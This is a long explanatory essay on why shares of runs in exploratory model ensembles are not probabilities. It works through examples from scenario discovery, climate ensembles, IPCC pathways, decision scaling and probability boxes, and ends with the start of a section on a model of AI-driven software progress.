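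This is the probability that the real dam fails only if three things hold. First, the density *p* must express what somebody believes about the inputs. Second, it must reflect how the inputs depend on each other. In the toy project, 11 percent of flat runs arrived within 2 years when distance and progress were independent, but 22 percent did when long distances went with slow progress. Somebody who expects the second pattern can't use 11 percent as a probability, even if they think both flat ranges are right. Third, the model must be right about which inputs make the dam fail.

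People rarely trust a model completely. Suppose an engineer believes the inputs' distribution and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the model is sound. If the probability of failure is 30 percent when the model is sound, that case contributes 0.8 × 30 = 24 percentage points to the overall probability. The engineer may have no idea what will happen if the model is unsound, so the remaining 20 percent could add anything from 0 to 20 points. The overall probability of failure is then between 24 and 44 percent.

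Extra runs don't narrow that gap. With 1,000 random runs, chance alone moves a share of 30 percent by up to about 3 points either way, and with 100,000 runs by about 0.3 points. The additional runs make the share more precise, but they don't make it a better probability if nobody believes the density or the model.

### Starr's domain criterion

Analysts who decline to state probabilities still often score policies by a fraction of runs. Under the domain criterion, a policy's score is the share of futures in which it meets its goals. The CEVE 421/521 course notes *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* group this criterion with measures of whether a policy performs well enough, rather than how far it falls short of the best.

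The name comes from Martin Starr, whose 1966 version was different. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, Starr gave equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the futures, then chose the option with the highest expected value under the largest share of those assignments. He preferred this to giving every future the same probability, which he thought made the choice too sensitive to one particular set of probabilities.

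Starr's version depends on how somebody lists the futures, though. Suppose a levee is worth building if the probability of a wet century is above 30 percent. If the only futures are wet and dry, building is better under 70 percent of the possible assignments. Now split the dry future into mildly dry and very dry, and suppose the levee is equally useless in both. The possible assignments form a triangle, and those that give the wet future more than 30 percent form a smaller triangle with sides 0.7 times as long. Its area is 0.7², or 49 percent of the whole, so Starr's rule now favours not building. Nobody has learned anything about the weather. (Giving the three futures a third each would still favour building, so the two rules really are different.)

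Starr's rule can also reject an option because a near-copy was added, which Mogensen and Thorstad explain by comparing the rule to an election. If 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, the mix wins. But if a second, slightly different mix is on the ballot and the 60 percent divide evenly between the two, the tax wins with 40 percent. Counting where an option is *good enough* avoids this, because a voter can approve of both mixes. This is one argument for the later version of the criterion.

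Both versions need some way to measure how large a set of possibilities is. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss an old objection from the statistician Leonard Savage, that anyone who puts weights on probability assignments can use them to average the assignments and get a single probability for each future. They suggest that someone who thinks no assignment is the correct one could reply that the weights aren't probabilities, since probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

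They find this reply much less plausible when the weights are on the futures themselves, because exactly one future will happen. Weighting the futures evenly then works like a flat probability distribution. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the share of successes is the policy's expected value under that distribution. Some early users of such scores acknowledged this. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a robustness measure that counts acceptable outcomes, and noted that this was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability.

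The weights given to scenarios can decide which option is chosen, even in a very small example. The course notes compare three options by their regret in three scenarios. With equal weights, the third option has the lowest average regret, at 4.0 compared with 4.3 for the second. The notes point out that the weights don't have to be equal. If the first scenario gets 40 percent and the others 30 percent each, the second option has the lowest average regret, at 4.5 compared with 4.7 for the third.

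### A wider range reverses the ranking

Changing the range of one input has the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose policy A succeeds when economic growth is below 4 percent a year, and policy B succeeds when it is above 3 percent. The analyst samples growth flat, starting from zero:

| Range of growth | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 67% | 50% |
| 0 to 7 | 57% | 57% |
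| 0 to 10 | 40% | 70% |

An analyst who samples growth rates only up to 6 would recommend A, and one who samples up to 10 would recommend B. They agree about how both policies perform at every growth rate. Their recommendations differ because 40 percent of the runs in the wider range are above 6, where only B succeeds.

Few people who raise the top of a range from 6 to 10 think there is a 40 percent chance of growth above 6. Suppose someone gives growth above 6 a 10 percent chance and spreads the other 90 percent evenly from 0 to 6. A then has a 0.9 × 67 = 60 percent chance of success and B has 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55 percent, so A is still ahead. The two are equally likely to succeed when the chance of growth above 6 is one in seven, about 14 percent.

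Both policies succeed when growth is between 3 and 4, but only A succeeds below 3 and only B succeeds above 4. So if all that matters is whether the policy succeeds, A is the better choice for anyone who thinks growth below 3 is more likely than growth above 4. This holds for every range in the table, so the client can ask an economist which of the two is more likely.

### 89 runs out of 882

The same problem arises in a real ensemble. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the exploratory-modelling package EMA Workbench, uses data from a 2010 article by Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert. The data contain 882 runs of a model with nine uncertain inputs, most of them about energy from biomass. Bryant and Lempert marked 89 of the runs as cases of interest.

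The tutorial then uses the PRIM algorithm (patient rule induction method) to look for a short description of those 89. As *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov 2019) explains, PRIM starts with a box that holds every run. It tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the box with the highest share of cases of interest. It repeats this to produce a series of smaller and smaller boxes, and the analyst picks one. In the tutorial, each slice is about a tenth of the runs still in the box.

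The smallest box in the tutorial puts limits on six of the nine inputs and holds 45 runs, all of which are cases of interest. Its density (the share of its runs that are of interest) is therefore 100 percent. Its coverage (the share of all cases of interest that it holds) is 45/89, or 51 percent.

The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing a larger box with limits on four inputs. It then repeats the search on ten resampled versions of the data to check whether those limits are due to chance in the sample. Three of the four inputs appear in all ten searches, and the fourth appears in nine. A separate significance test suggests that the fourth limit could still be due to chance, so the tutorial drops it.

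| Box | Runs | Cases of interest | Coverage | Density | Inputs limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |
| Larger | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| Final | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% | 3 |

The final box describes futures in which biomass is scarce, its backstop price is high, and demand responds only weakly to price. The other 21 cases of interest are scattered among the 787 runs outside the box, and the search finds no second box that describes them well.

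The number of runs in the final box depends mostly on the ranges sampled. The box takes up about 56 percent of the sampled range of biomass supply, 37 percent of the range of demand elasticity and 45 percent of the range of the backstop price. Multiplying these gives 9 percent, close to the 11 percent of runs that the box contains. With wider ranges, the same box would have held fewer of the runs. Arzamasov notes that analysts usually draw the inputs from a uniform distribution because nobody knows or agrees on the real one. A result of 89 out of 882 runs therefore doesn't mean a 10 percent risk.

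The fraction also depends on how the analyst defines a case of interest. If cases of interest are the costliest tenth of the runs, the fraction will be 10 percent in any ensemble.

To turn the result into a risk, somebody has to say how likely the world is to be in the box. If that probability is *b*, and the runs inside and outside the box are fair samples of what could happen there, the risk is

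$$\frac{68}{95}\,b + \frac{21}{787}\,(1-b)$$

| Probability of being in the box | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 35% |
| 11% (share of runs) | 10% | 76% |
| 30% | 23% | 92% |

Coverage changes along with the risk, as it did in the toy project. The final box's density stays at 72 percent in the table only because the calculation gives all the runs inside the box the same weight. The smallest box's density stays at 100 percent under any weighting of its 45 runs, though new runs might include exceptions. Arzamasov warns that when PRIM has few runs, its boxes are largely random.

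### A histogram of climate sensitivity

Climateprediction.net asked volunteers to run a climate model on their own computers. According to openDemocracy, more than 100,000 people from 150 countries took part, and at the start of 2005 the largest published ensemble from a complex climate model had only 53 members. The project's first analysis used 2,578 simulations and varied six parameters.

David Stainforth and his colleagues published that analysis in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (2005). Statistical estimates had allowed climate sensitivities well above 5 °C, but forecasters had left them out of their ranges because no full climate model had produced one that high. The new ensemble produced sensitivities from under 2 to over 11 °C.

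The paper's histogram of these sensitivities has a peak and a long tail, much like a probability distribution. But in slides for a talk, Stainforth says the project aimed to find combinations of parameters that barely change the average climate but have a large effect on sensitivity. He labels the chart a frequency distribution, and the first interpretation he offers is "A range of plausible possibilities".

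The peak could have several causes that have little to do with the real climate. Perhaps some of the parameters hardly affect sensitivity, or the project varied them too little. If four of the six made no difference, every run that changed only those four would give a sensitivity near the standard model's and make the peak taller. The count also depends on whether each run or each version of the model counts as one result. Another chart in the paper, of global temperature over the course of the runs, shows 2,017 distinct simulations from only 414 versions, because many versions ran more than once from different starting conditions. The paper therefore also plots the versions separately.

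A single realistic version of the model with a sensitivity above 5 °C is enough to show that such models exist, so the histogram's shape doesn't matter for the puzzle about high sensitivities.

### Shares of pathways in the IPCC's database

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report drew on a database of emissions pathways, most of them from models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Research groups submitted the pathways voluntarily. They came from many studies with different questions, whereas the emissions scenarios of 2000 came from one project.

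Of the 1,202 pathways that passed the IPCC's checks and received a climate assessment, 97 limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. The median pathway in that group reaches net-zero greenhouse-gas emissions in 2098. Only 50 of the 97 reach net zero this century, and the median is the 49th to do so. If two of those 50 had not done so, the median would have been "after 2100".

*Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) measures how much such figures depend on who submitted the most pathways. One model, REMIND, supplied 41 of the 97. Without it, the median cut in greenhouse-gas emissions by 2030 rises from 43 to 50 percent, because its pathways cut emissions more slowly at first than those of most other models. Governments wrote the 43 percent figure into a United Nations climate agreement in 2022. *Uneven representation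 of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, CICERO, concludes that the headline findings could have been different if other groups had submitted more pathways.

An obvious correction is to count each model once or each study once, and these two choices move the median net-zero year in opposite directions. In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity*, Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) instead weight each pathway by multiplying its relevance to the question by its quality, then dividing by a number that grows with how many similar pathways the database contains. The last row of the table shows the effect of the similarity adjustment alone.

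| Weighting | Median net-zero year for greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
| Each pathway equally | 2098 |
| Each study equally | 2085 |
| Each model equally | After 2100 |
| Less weight for similar pathways | 2088 |

Some results depend much less on the weighting. The median year of net-zero *carbon dioxide* barely changes when Sognnaes and Peters remove the largest models, or when Beath and colleagues reweight the pathways. Checking which findings change little under such adjustments seems more useful than looking for a single correct set of weights.

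Reweighting can correct for duplicates. An earlier IPCC report did this crudely by leaving 13 nearly identical pathways from one group out of its emissions statistics. But no weighting can represent pathways nobody modelled. Beath and colleagues also warn that people could choose weights to suit a preferred story, and that giving unusual pathways more weight might encourage groups to produce unrealistic ones.

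None of these weightings turns a share of pathways into a probability. Pollsters can reweight an unrepresentative sample because they know the population it should represent, but Sognnaes and Peters note that it is unclear what population the pathways should represent. The 97 pathways were chosen because they meet the 1.5 °C limit, so they can't show how likely the world is to meet it. Many pathways from ENGAGE, the study that contributed the most pathways to the group, were designed not to reach net zero this century. Sognnaes and Peters call giving each pathway equal weight "an easy choice, but it is not a neutral choice", and they warn that readers can mistake the published percentiles for confidence intervals.

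### How people fill in missing probabilities

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that when people assign probabilities to a list of possibilities, they are biased towards giving each one the same probability. They suggested that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts showed it.

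The wording of a question can also imply a list. Someone asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week might think of two possibilities (it will or it won't) or of seven days. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 study of such shifts in framing by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. It mostly confirmed the original findings, but the effects were weaker and some of them were not consistently supported. Asking for a range doesn't solve the problem, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the list had a similar effect when people gave a lower and an upper probability.

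If the effect carries over to policy reports, a reader who sees four failure scenarios may lean towards giving each a 25% probability. An analyst who splits one scenario in two to make a slide clearer could then make that kind of failure seem more likely. The evidence is indirect, since these experiments asked people to judge events and didn't show them an ensemble. But it fits the warning, from the dispute over the 2000 emissions scenarios, that readers will supply their own probabilities.

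### Wording an exploratory result

An analyst can make the wrong reading less likely by reporting counts of runs with their ranges, and by avoiding words such as "risk", "chance" and "likely". Here are some possible wordings for the cases above:

| Misleading | Better |
|---|---|
| Policy B is more robust, with a 70% success rate. | A fails if growth reaches 4 percent, and B fails if growth is 3 percent or less. We sampled growth evenly from 0 to 10 percent and did not estimate how likely any rate is. |
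| There is a 10% risk of a bad outcome. | 89 of our 882 runs were cases of interest. Of these, 68 had scarce biomass, a high backstop price and demand that responds weakly to price. |
| Climate sensitivity is probably near the peak of the histogram. | Some realistic versions of this model have a sensitivity above 5 °C. The number of versions at each value reflects which settings we tried. |
| The world has a 52% chance of reaching net zero this century if it meets the 1.5 °C limit. | 50 of the 97 submitted pathways that meet the limit reach net zero this century. One model supplied 41 of the 97. |

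The better wordings are longer, and an editor may cut the second sentence. Putting the condition for failure first, as in the first row, keeps the shortened version correct. The same wording suits a model of AI progress that samples its inputs evenly.

An analyst who has a belief about probabilities can add it separately: "We think there is a 5 percent chance that biomass will be scarce, its backstop price will be high and demand will be unresponsive. Across all futures, the risk of a bad outcome is about 6 percent." A reader who disagrees with the 5 percent can replace it and recalculate the risk from the same runs.

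## Methods that use both

The wording about biomass adds a belief only after the runs are finished, and several planning methods use the same order. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) describes how water planners moved from maximising expected utility to looking for vulnerable futures before assigning likelihoods to them. Some of these methods need a full distribution at the end, while others need only a range or a judgement about whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

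### How likely would it have to be?

Suppose an organisation can prepare for the milestone in the toy project. Preparing costs 1 million dollars and avoids a loss of 4 million if the milestone comes within 4 years. If it comes later, preparing achieves nothing. If *p* is the probability that it comes within 4 years, preparing saves 4*p* on average and costs 1, so the two options are equally good when *p* is 25 percent. In general,

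$$\text{break-even probability} = \frac{\text{cost of preparing}}{\text{loss avoided}}$$

The table compares this with the three forecasts for the project, which came from the slow triangle, the flat distribution and the fast triangle.

| Loss avoided | Break-even | Forecast of 33% | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 25% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 2 million | 50% | Don't prepare | Either | Prepare |
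| 1.25 million | 80% | Don't prepare | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |

One forecast is twice another, but the disagreement about progress affects the organisation's decision only in the middle row.

Real models rarely have one fixed loss, so the calculation takes a few more steps:

1. Run a wide ensemble and record how much better or worse off the organisation is in each run if it prepares.
2. Search for a short description of the runs in which preparing pays.
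3. Average the gains over the runs that fit the description, and separately over all the others.
4. Find the probability of the description at which the two averages balance.
5. Look for evidence that the true probability is above or below that.

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, did this for a container terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. High-voltage cables run underneath the terminal, 2.8 m above mean sea level. The port could protect them cheaply during its next major upgrade, for an assumed 1 percent of the upgrade's cost. If it didn't, and flooding later became too frequent, it would have to upgrade again early and write off what remained of the terminal's value. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the saving from protecting the cables now, as a share of the upgrade's cost, is

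$$e^{-0.05\tau}\,\frac{L-\tau}{L} - 0.01$$

where *L* is the terminal's lifetime in years and *τ* is the number of years until flooding becomes too frequent. If that takes longer than the lifetime, the port simply loses its 1 percent.

For example, say flooding becomes too frequent after 50 years. Discounting reduces money at that date to 8 percent of its value today. A terminal built to last 75 years would still have a third of its value, so the port would save 2.7 percent of the upgrade's cost and come out 1.7 percent ahead. If the terminal were built to last 60 years, the port would be only 0.4 percent ahead, and if it were built to last 50 years, the port would have wasted the money.

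Sriver and colleagues used both kinds of sampling in the ensemble. For the three inputs that describe the familiar part of sea-level rise, they fitted a probability distribution to about two centuries of observations. They treated five others as deeply uncertain: the speed and starting date of an abrupt rise from melting ice, the spread of hourly water levels around the mean, the terminal's lifetime, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. They sampled these five evenly with 500 Latin hypercube points, and at each point averaged the saving over 700 equally likely combinations of the first three.

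Someone has to decide which inputs are deeply uncertain and which are well understood. Sriver and colleagues point out that treating a well-understood input as deeply uncertain requires extra runs and makes the results harder to analyse, while the opposite mistake may produce a policy that fails in futures nobody explored.

Protecting the cables saved money at 173 of the 500 points. The computer's search found three conditions that describe most of these:

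- Melting ice suddenly adds at least 14 mm a year to sea-level rise, plus 0.3 mm for every year after 2010 that the rise takes to begin.
- The terminal lasts at least 50 years.
- The spread of hourly water levels grows by at least 3 percent or so.

Of the 113 points that met all three conditions, 109 saved money. Sriver and colleagues then solved

$$P\,\bar S_{\text{inside}} + (1-P)\,\bar S_{\text{outside}} = 0$$

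where the two averages are the mean savings at points that do and don't meet the conditions. The answer was 7 percent, which implies that the average gain inside the region is about 13 times the average loss outside it (93/7).

Next came the evidence. Two published assessments of sea-level rise, after some adjustments, put the chance of the first condition at about 14 and 16 percent. If the three conditions are independent, the other two together need a probability of at least 44 to 50 percent to bring the total up to 7. That works out at roughly 67 percent each if they are equally likely. But the port had never kept a terminal for 50 years, and the third condition was at the high end of the available evidence. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably leave the cables alone. (An extended analysis of four of the port's facilities found one where protection might be worthwhile.)

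They also ran a full Monte Carlo forecast, with distributions on the sea-level inputs and on the amount of flooding the port would tolerate. Protection had less than a 1 percent chance of paying for itself unless the terminal lasted more than about 50 years, and only a 16 percent chance if it lasted 100. The forecast led to the same recommendation, which shows that the port lost nothing here by leaving the probabilities until last. The agreement isn't an independent check, though, because both analyses used the same two assessments of sea-level rise. The port also learned which facts would change the answer. For example, a manager with good reason to expect an 80-year lifetime can see that the remaining question is about storm surges.

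The 7 percent still depends on implicit weights, because Sriver and colleagues averaged the savings separately inside and outside the region, weighting all points equally within each group. They call 7 percent a lower bound, since the futures with the largest savings may well be the least likely. If more realistic weights halved the average gain inside the region, the break-even probability would rise to about 13 percent. But it could also fall, because 64 of the 173 money-saving points lie outside the region, and giving them more weight than the other points there would reduce the average loss outside.

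The method also needs all the costs and benefits in one unit, which the port had but the parties to a river dispute often lack. It works best with two options and one region. With three options and several regions, the analyst has to compare sets of probabilities, and the client no longer has a single number to think about.

### Counting projections after a stress test

With a break-even probability, the client still has to judge what is likely. Decision scaling, a method from water engineering, uses climate models to roughly estimate this.

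Water planners usually start with the climate models. They take a set of projections, adjust them to the local scale, feed them through models of the river and the reservoir, and see what happens. Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012), in *Decision scaling*, object that climate projections are a poor way to discover dangers. Even a large set has few members compared with the thousands of artificial climates that a computer can generate, and biases in the models may hide plausible risks. The projections could still help to show which of two broad kinds of future is more likely. So Brown and colleagues reverse the order:

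1. Agree with the people who depend on the system on what counts as unacceptable performance.
2. Run a model of the system through every remotely plausible climate, without asking how likely each one is, and map where performance becomes unacceptable.
3. Place the climate projections on the map and count how many fall in each region.

Their example is a simplified reservoir system based on the one that supplies Boston. They required it to meet demand in full 95 percent of the time, a typical planning target. To find which climate features mattered, they simulated 50,000 years of inflows and cut them into 50-year periods. Average inflow explained 98 percent of the variation in reliability between periods. That let them replace a chain of models with one simple function of average temperature and rainfall, which is quick to evaluate for any number of projections.

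Reliability fell below 95 percent where the climate got much warmer without getting much wetter, because more water evaporates and less reaches the rivers. Brown and colleagues then placed 39 projections on the map. Reliability stayed above 95 percent in the projections with the most warming. The projections near or below that threshold combined fairly strong warming with little extra rain. A planner who had tested only the hottest projections to cover the worst case would have missed them.

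Brown and colleagues gave every projection the same weight, so each one adds 1/39, or 2.6 percentage points, to the probability of its region. They would have preferred to use Bayes' theorem:

$$\Pr(\text{climate}\mid\text{projection}) \propto \Pr(\text{projection}\mid\text{climate})\,\Pr(\text{climate})$$

The first factor on the right measures the models' skill, meaning how often they project, for example, a dry century when one is coming. Weather forecasters can estimate this kind of skill because they see the outcome every day, but nobody has compared a series of centuries with their projections. Brown and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as a way to weight risks and decide which to deal with first, not as the actual chance of a dry climate. They suggest that in some cases the probabilities might serve as a tie-breaker.

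That modest use is easier to defend than a precise percentage, because a research group that submits three versions of its model is counted three times, much as one modelling team supplied 41 of the IPCC's 97 pathways. Removing a few duplicates wouldn't change the majority if 35 of 39 projections fell on one side of the line, but it could if the split were 20 to 19. All 39 projections also assumed the same emissions scenario, so they leave out the disagreement over emissions between Schneider and the SRES contributors.

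Decision scaling works less well when long-run averages don't determine how the system performs. Brown and colleagues give the example of brief floods in small basins. These floods depend mostly on local weather, so a map of average temperature and rainfall would have no clear line between safe and dangerous climates.

Two later studies replaced the simple count with a statistical model. According to Ciullo and colleagues, Shortridge and Zaitchik (2018) used a standard robust decision making analysis to find the critical regions, then fitted a Bayesian model to climate projections to estimate the probability of each region. Taner and colleagues (2019) started from decision scaling and added a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that influence it. A planner can use the network to assign high water demand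 a greater probability in a hot, dry future, for example. Ciullo and colleagues think planners are less likely to adopt these approaches because they require extra modelling and expertise.

More modelling also doesn't settle whose beliefs to use. *A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties* criticises treating all projections as equally likely, because doing so can underestimate risks and hide deep uncertainty. It proposes exploring the ensemble first, then applying a small set of probability distributions that represent different subjective beliefs. To avoid rerunning the model for each belief, the analyst needs a way to reuse the runs.

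### One ensemble, many beliefs

The reweighting that Ciullo and colleagues used on the Po does this by giving each run a weight equal to the belief density divided by the sampling density. They note that importance sampling uses the same arithmetic. In that standard technique, the analyst already knows the belief and chooses where to put the runs. With the Po reweighting, the runs already exist and the analyst can change the belief repeatedly.

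The cost, as on the Po, is that uneven weights waste runs. The equivalent number of equally weighted runs, called the effective sample size, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. We can work it out exactly for one input with a flat sample and a triangular belief. Let *u* be the input's position in its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The flat density is 1 everywhere, and a triangle that peaks at the bottom has density 2(1 − *u*), so that is also the weight. The average weight is 1. The average squared weight is

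$$\int_0^1 4(1-u)^2\,du = \frac{4}{3}$$

and *n* runs are therefore worth *n* × 1²/(4/3), or 75 percent of *n*. The result is the same wherever in the range the triangle peaks. If the analyst changes several independent inputs in this way, the percentages multiply.

| Inputs changed from flat to triangular | Share of the runs' worth kept | Worth of 1,000 runs | Runs needed for the worth of 1,000 |
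|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 750 | 1,333 |
| 3 | 42% | 422 | 2,370 |
| 5 | 24% | 237 | 4,214 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 56 | 17,758 |

With an effective sample size of 56 runs, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 runs. The larger error would still be small enough to distinguish the share from a break-even probability of 25 percent, but not from one of 45 percent.

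A triangular distribution also expresses a fairly mild belief. Someone who is sure that an input lies in a particular tenth of its range can keep only 10 percent of the runs, and being equally sure about three inputs leaves one run in a thousand. With so few runs left, it makes more sense to run the model again.

Beliefs about how inputs depend on each other can go into the weights too. Let *u* be the position of distance in its range and *v* the position of progress, and suppose somebody thinks that longer distances tend to go with slower progress. One way to express this is the weight

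$$w = 1 - (1-2u)(1-2v)$$

Under this weighting, a run with the longest distance and the slowest progress counts twice, and one with the longest distance and the fastest progress gets zero weight, but each input's own distribution stays uniform. The chance of reaching the milestone within 2 years rises from 11 to 16 percent, and the effective sample size is 90 percent of the number of runs. Reweighting can't make distance and progress move in exact opposition, however, because every possible project would then lie on a single line through the ensemble, and random runs would almost never land on it.

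Analysts can also fail to notice that an ensemble has no runs in part of the range a forecaster considers possible. Suppose the ensemble stops at 2 units a year, and a forecaster gives faster progress a 10 percent chance and spreads the other 90 percent according to the slow triangle. The weights will average 0.9 instead of 1, because no runs cover the other tenth of the probability. Software often rescales weights to average 1, which hides the gap and gives the forecaster a 33 percent chance of arriving within 4 years. Without rescaling, the runs show that the chance is at least 30 percent, and the missing tenth could add as much as 10 points. In a model this simple, we can see that every project faster than 2 units a year arrives in time, so the right answer is 40 percent. Analysts should therefore check the average weight before rescaling.

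### Bounds when nobody can choose a distribution

The range of 30 to 40 percent is an imprecise probability. Some researchers think that an imprecise probability is usually the right answer when information is scarce, and that analysts should calculate with ranges from the start.

The case for using both rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, separate variability, which comes from real differences or randomness, from partial ignorance, which comes from poor measurement or a lack of knowledge. Rainfall is an example of variability because it changes from year to year however well we measure it, while the roughness of a particular pipe can be a case of partial ignorance because it has some value that we don't know.

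The ten cost items in the earlier example show why this might matter. When each item was drawn independently from a flat distribution, the total rarely exceeded 8 million dollars, because low values for some items usually offset high values for others. If the items vary independently from one project to the next, a company with many projects can rely on this offsetting. If they are ten fixed prices that nobody has looked up, the total is already settled, and many of the prices may turn out to be high. Someone who treats the items as simply unknown, and assumes nothing about how they are related, can conclude only that the total is between 0 and 10 million dollars.

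Analysts often handle the two kinds of uncertainty with second-order Monte Carlo simulation. An outer loop draws values for the unknown constants, and for each draw an inner loop simulates the variability. This separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but the outer loop still needs a distribution for every constant, and Ferson and Ginzburg object that assuming one is often unjustified. *Interval Monte Carlo as an Alternative to Second-Order Sampling* also found that, when many parameters were uncertain, the second-order method could underestimate the upper bound on the risk that an animal population will collapse. This is probably because the highest risk occurs when many parameters are near their worst values at once, which random draws seldom produce.

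*What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) generalizes the objection. If a probability is the frequency with which something happens, a fixed constant doesn't have a distribution, and Monte Carlo methods can't carry ignorance about it through a calculation. Bayesians would reject the premise, because they use distributions to describe what a person believes about a constant. Philosophers haven't settled that dispute, but the practical case for bounds doesn't depend on it, because people who will never agree on one distribution may still agree on bounds that contain all of theirs.

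A probability box, or p-box, records such limits as two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that an input is at or below each possible value. If people know only the minimum and maximum, the box is a rectangle, and this probability could be anything from 0 to 1 at every value inside the range. The flat distribution, whose curve is the rectangle's diagonal, is one of many that fit in the box.

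Further information narrows the box. Ferson and colleagues derive the limits for an input whose average is also known. For a value *x* below the average,

$$\Pr(\text{input} \le x) \;\le\; \frac{\text{max} - \text{mean}}{\text{max} - x}$$

Suppose progress ranges from 0.5 to 2 units a year and averages 1. The chance that it is 0.75 or less is then at most (2 − 1)/(2 − 0.75), or 80 percent. Progress reaches that limit only if it has an 80 percent chance of being exactly 0.75 and a 20 percent chance of being exactly 2. Any higher chance of progress at or below 0.75 would bring the average below 1. The smallest possible chance is zero, since progress might always be exactly 1. The slow triangle, which has the same average, gives 31 percent.

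The computer can then do arithmetic on the boxes. To add two independent inputs, it cuts each input's lower curve into slices of equal probability and adds every slice of one to every slice of the other. Sorting the sums gives the lower curve of the total. The computer does the same for the upper curves. Other versions cover subtraction, multiplication and division. If every input has only a minimum and a maximum, the method reduces to interval analysis, which finds the smallest and largest possible results. For the toy project, these are 1 and 16 years.

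Ferson and colleagues tried this on a sum of four inputs about which an analyst might have different kinds of information. One had a known shape but uncertain parameters, one had a range and a most likely value, one had six measurements and one had a complete distribution. The average of the total had to lie between 1.4 and 2.3, and all possible totals were between about 0.5 and about 3. They compared these results with a calculation that gave each input a single maximum-entropy distribution. Within the limits they found, extreme totals could be much more probable than the single distributions implied, but weren't necessarily so.

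*Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) collects methods for building p-boxes from data or theory and for combining p-boxes from conflicting sources. A Dempster–Shafer structure, which is closely related to the p-box, assigns probabilities to intervals instead of single values, such as 40 percent to "between 1 and 3 years".

The toy project gives an interval that can guide a decision. With flat sampling of distance, the chance of arriving within 4 years depends only on the average rate of progress, and equals (4 × average − 2)/6. If people agree about distance, and also agree that the inputs are independent and that average progress is between 1 and 1.5 units a year, the chance is between 33 and 67 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution of the rate. An organisation that can avoid a loss of 4 million by preparing should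 prepare, because the whole interval is above the break-even probability of 25 percent. If it can avoid a loss of only 1.25 million, it shouldn't prepare, because the break-even probability is then 80 percent and the whole interval is below it.

Intervals widen quickly when people agree on less. If they know only that progress is between 0.5 and 2, average progress could be at either extreme, and the chance of arriving within 4 years could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Doubt about independence can widen the interval just as much. Even if everyone accepts both flat distributions, the chance could be 100 percent, as it was when longer projects always got faster teams, or close to zero, if nearly every team were slightly too slow for its distance. Intervals this wide are correct, but they add nothing to what the organisation knew before it built the model.

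Ferson's (2007) slides for a talk, *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*, give examples of such results, including a chance between 0 and 25 percent. That range would settle a decision with a break-even probability of 30 percent but not one with a break-even probability of 10 percent. Ferson also warns against treating an interval as a flat distribution, which rules out using the midpoint, 12.5 percent, as the chance.

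Sometimes the bounds are wider than the evidence requires. With the methods in Ferson and colleagues' first paper, an analyst can assume that inputs are independent or assume nothing about how they are related, but can't use the knowledge that two inputs are moderately correlated. The methods can also exaggerate the uncertainty if an input appears in a formula more than once. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is zero, but a calculation that treats the two appearances separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The bounds also account only for uncertainty in the inputs, so if the model itself is wrong, the truth can fall outside them.

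When the break-even probability falls inside the interval, the bounds can still help the organisation decide what to find out. If preparing avoids a loss of 2 million, the break-even probability is 50 percent, which corresponds to average progress of 1.25 units a year. The organisation then needs to know whether teams like this one average more or less than 1.25, but it doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution.

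## Flat ranges in a model of AI-driven software progress

A single model can also combine an even spread of runs with a stated probability. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models how fast AI would improve once AI systems could do all the research needed to improve AI. They give each of four uncertain inputs a lower and an upper bound, sample one uniformly and the other three log-uniformly, and report shares of runs as probabilities. They think the process will "probably (~60%)" compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

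The ranges represent beliefs, so this is a Monte Carlo forecast, but its distributions have the simple shapes common in exploratory ensembles. The model is therefore a good test of how much those shapes affect the results.

### The feedback loop

AI has improved because companies use more computing power (compute) and better software, which here means algorithms, data and everything else apart from compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half of recent progress. They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. In this scenario, compute then stays constant and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

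Better software then means more research labour, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers, and more labour improves the software further. However, each improvement is harder to find than the last. If *S* is the level of software, the two effects combine into

$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; S^{\,p-\beta}$$

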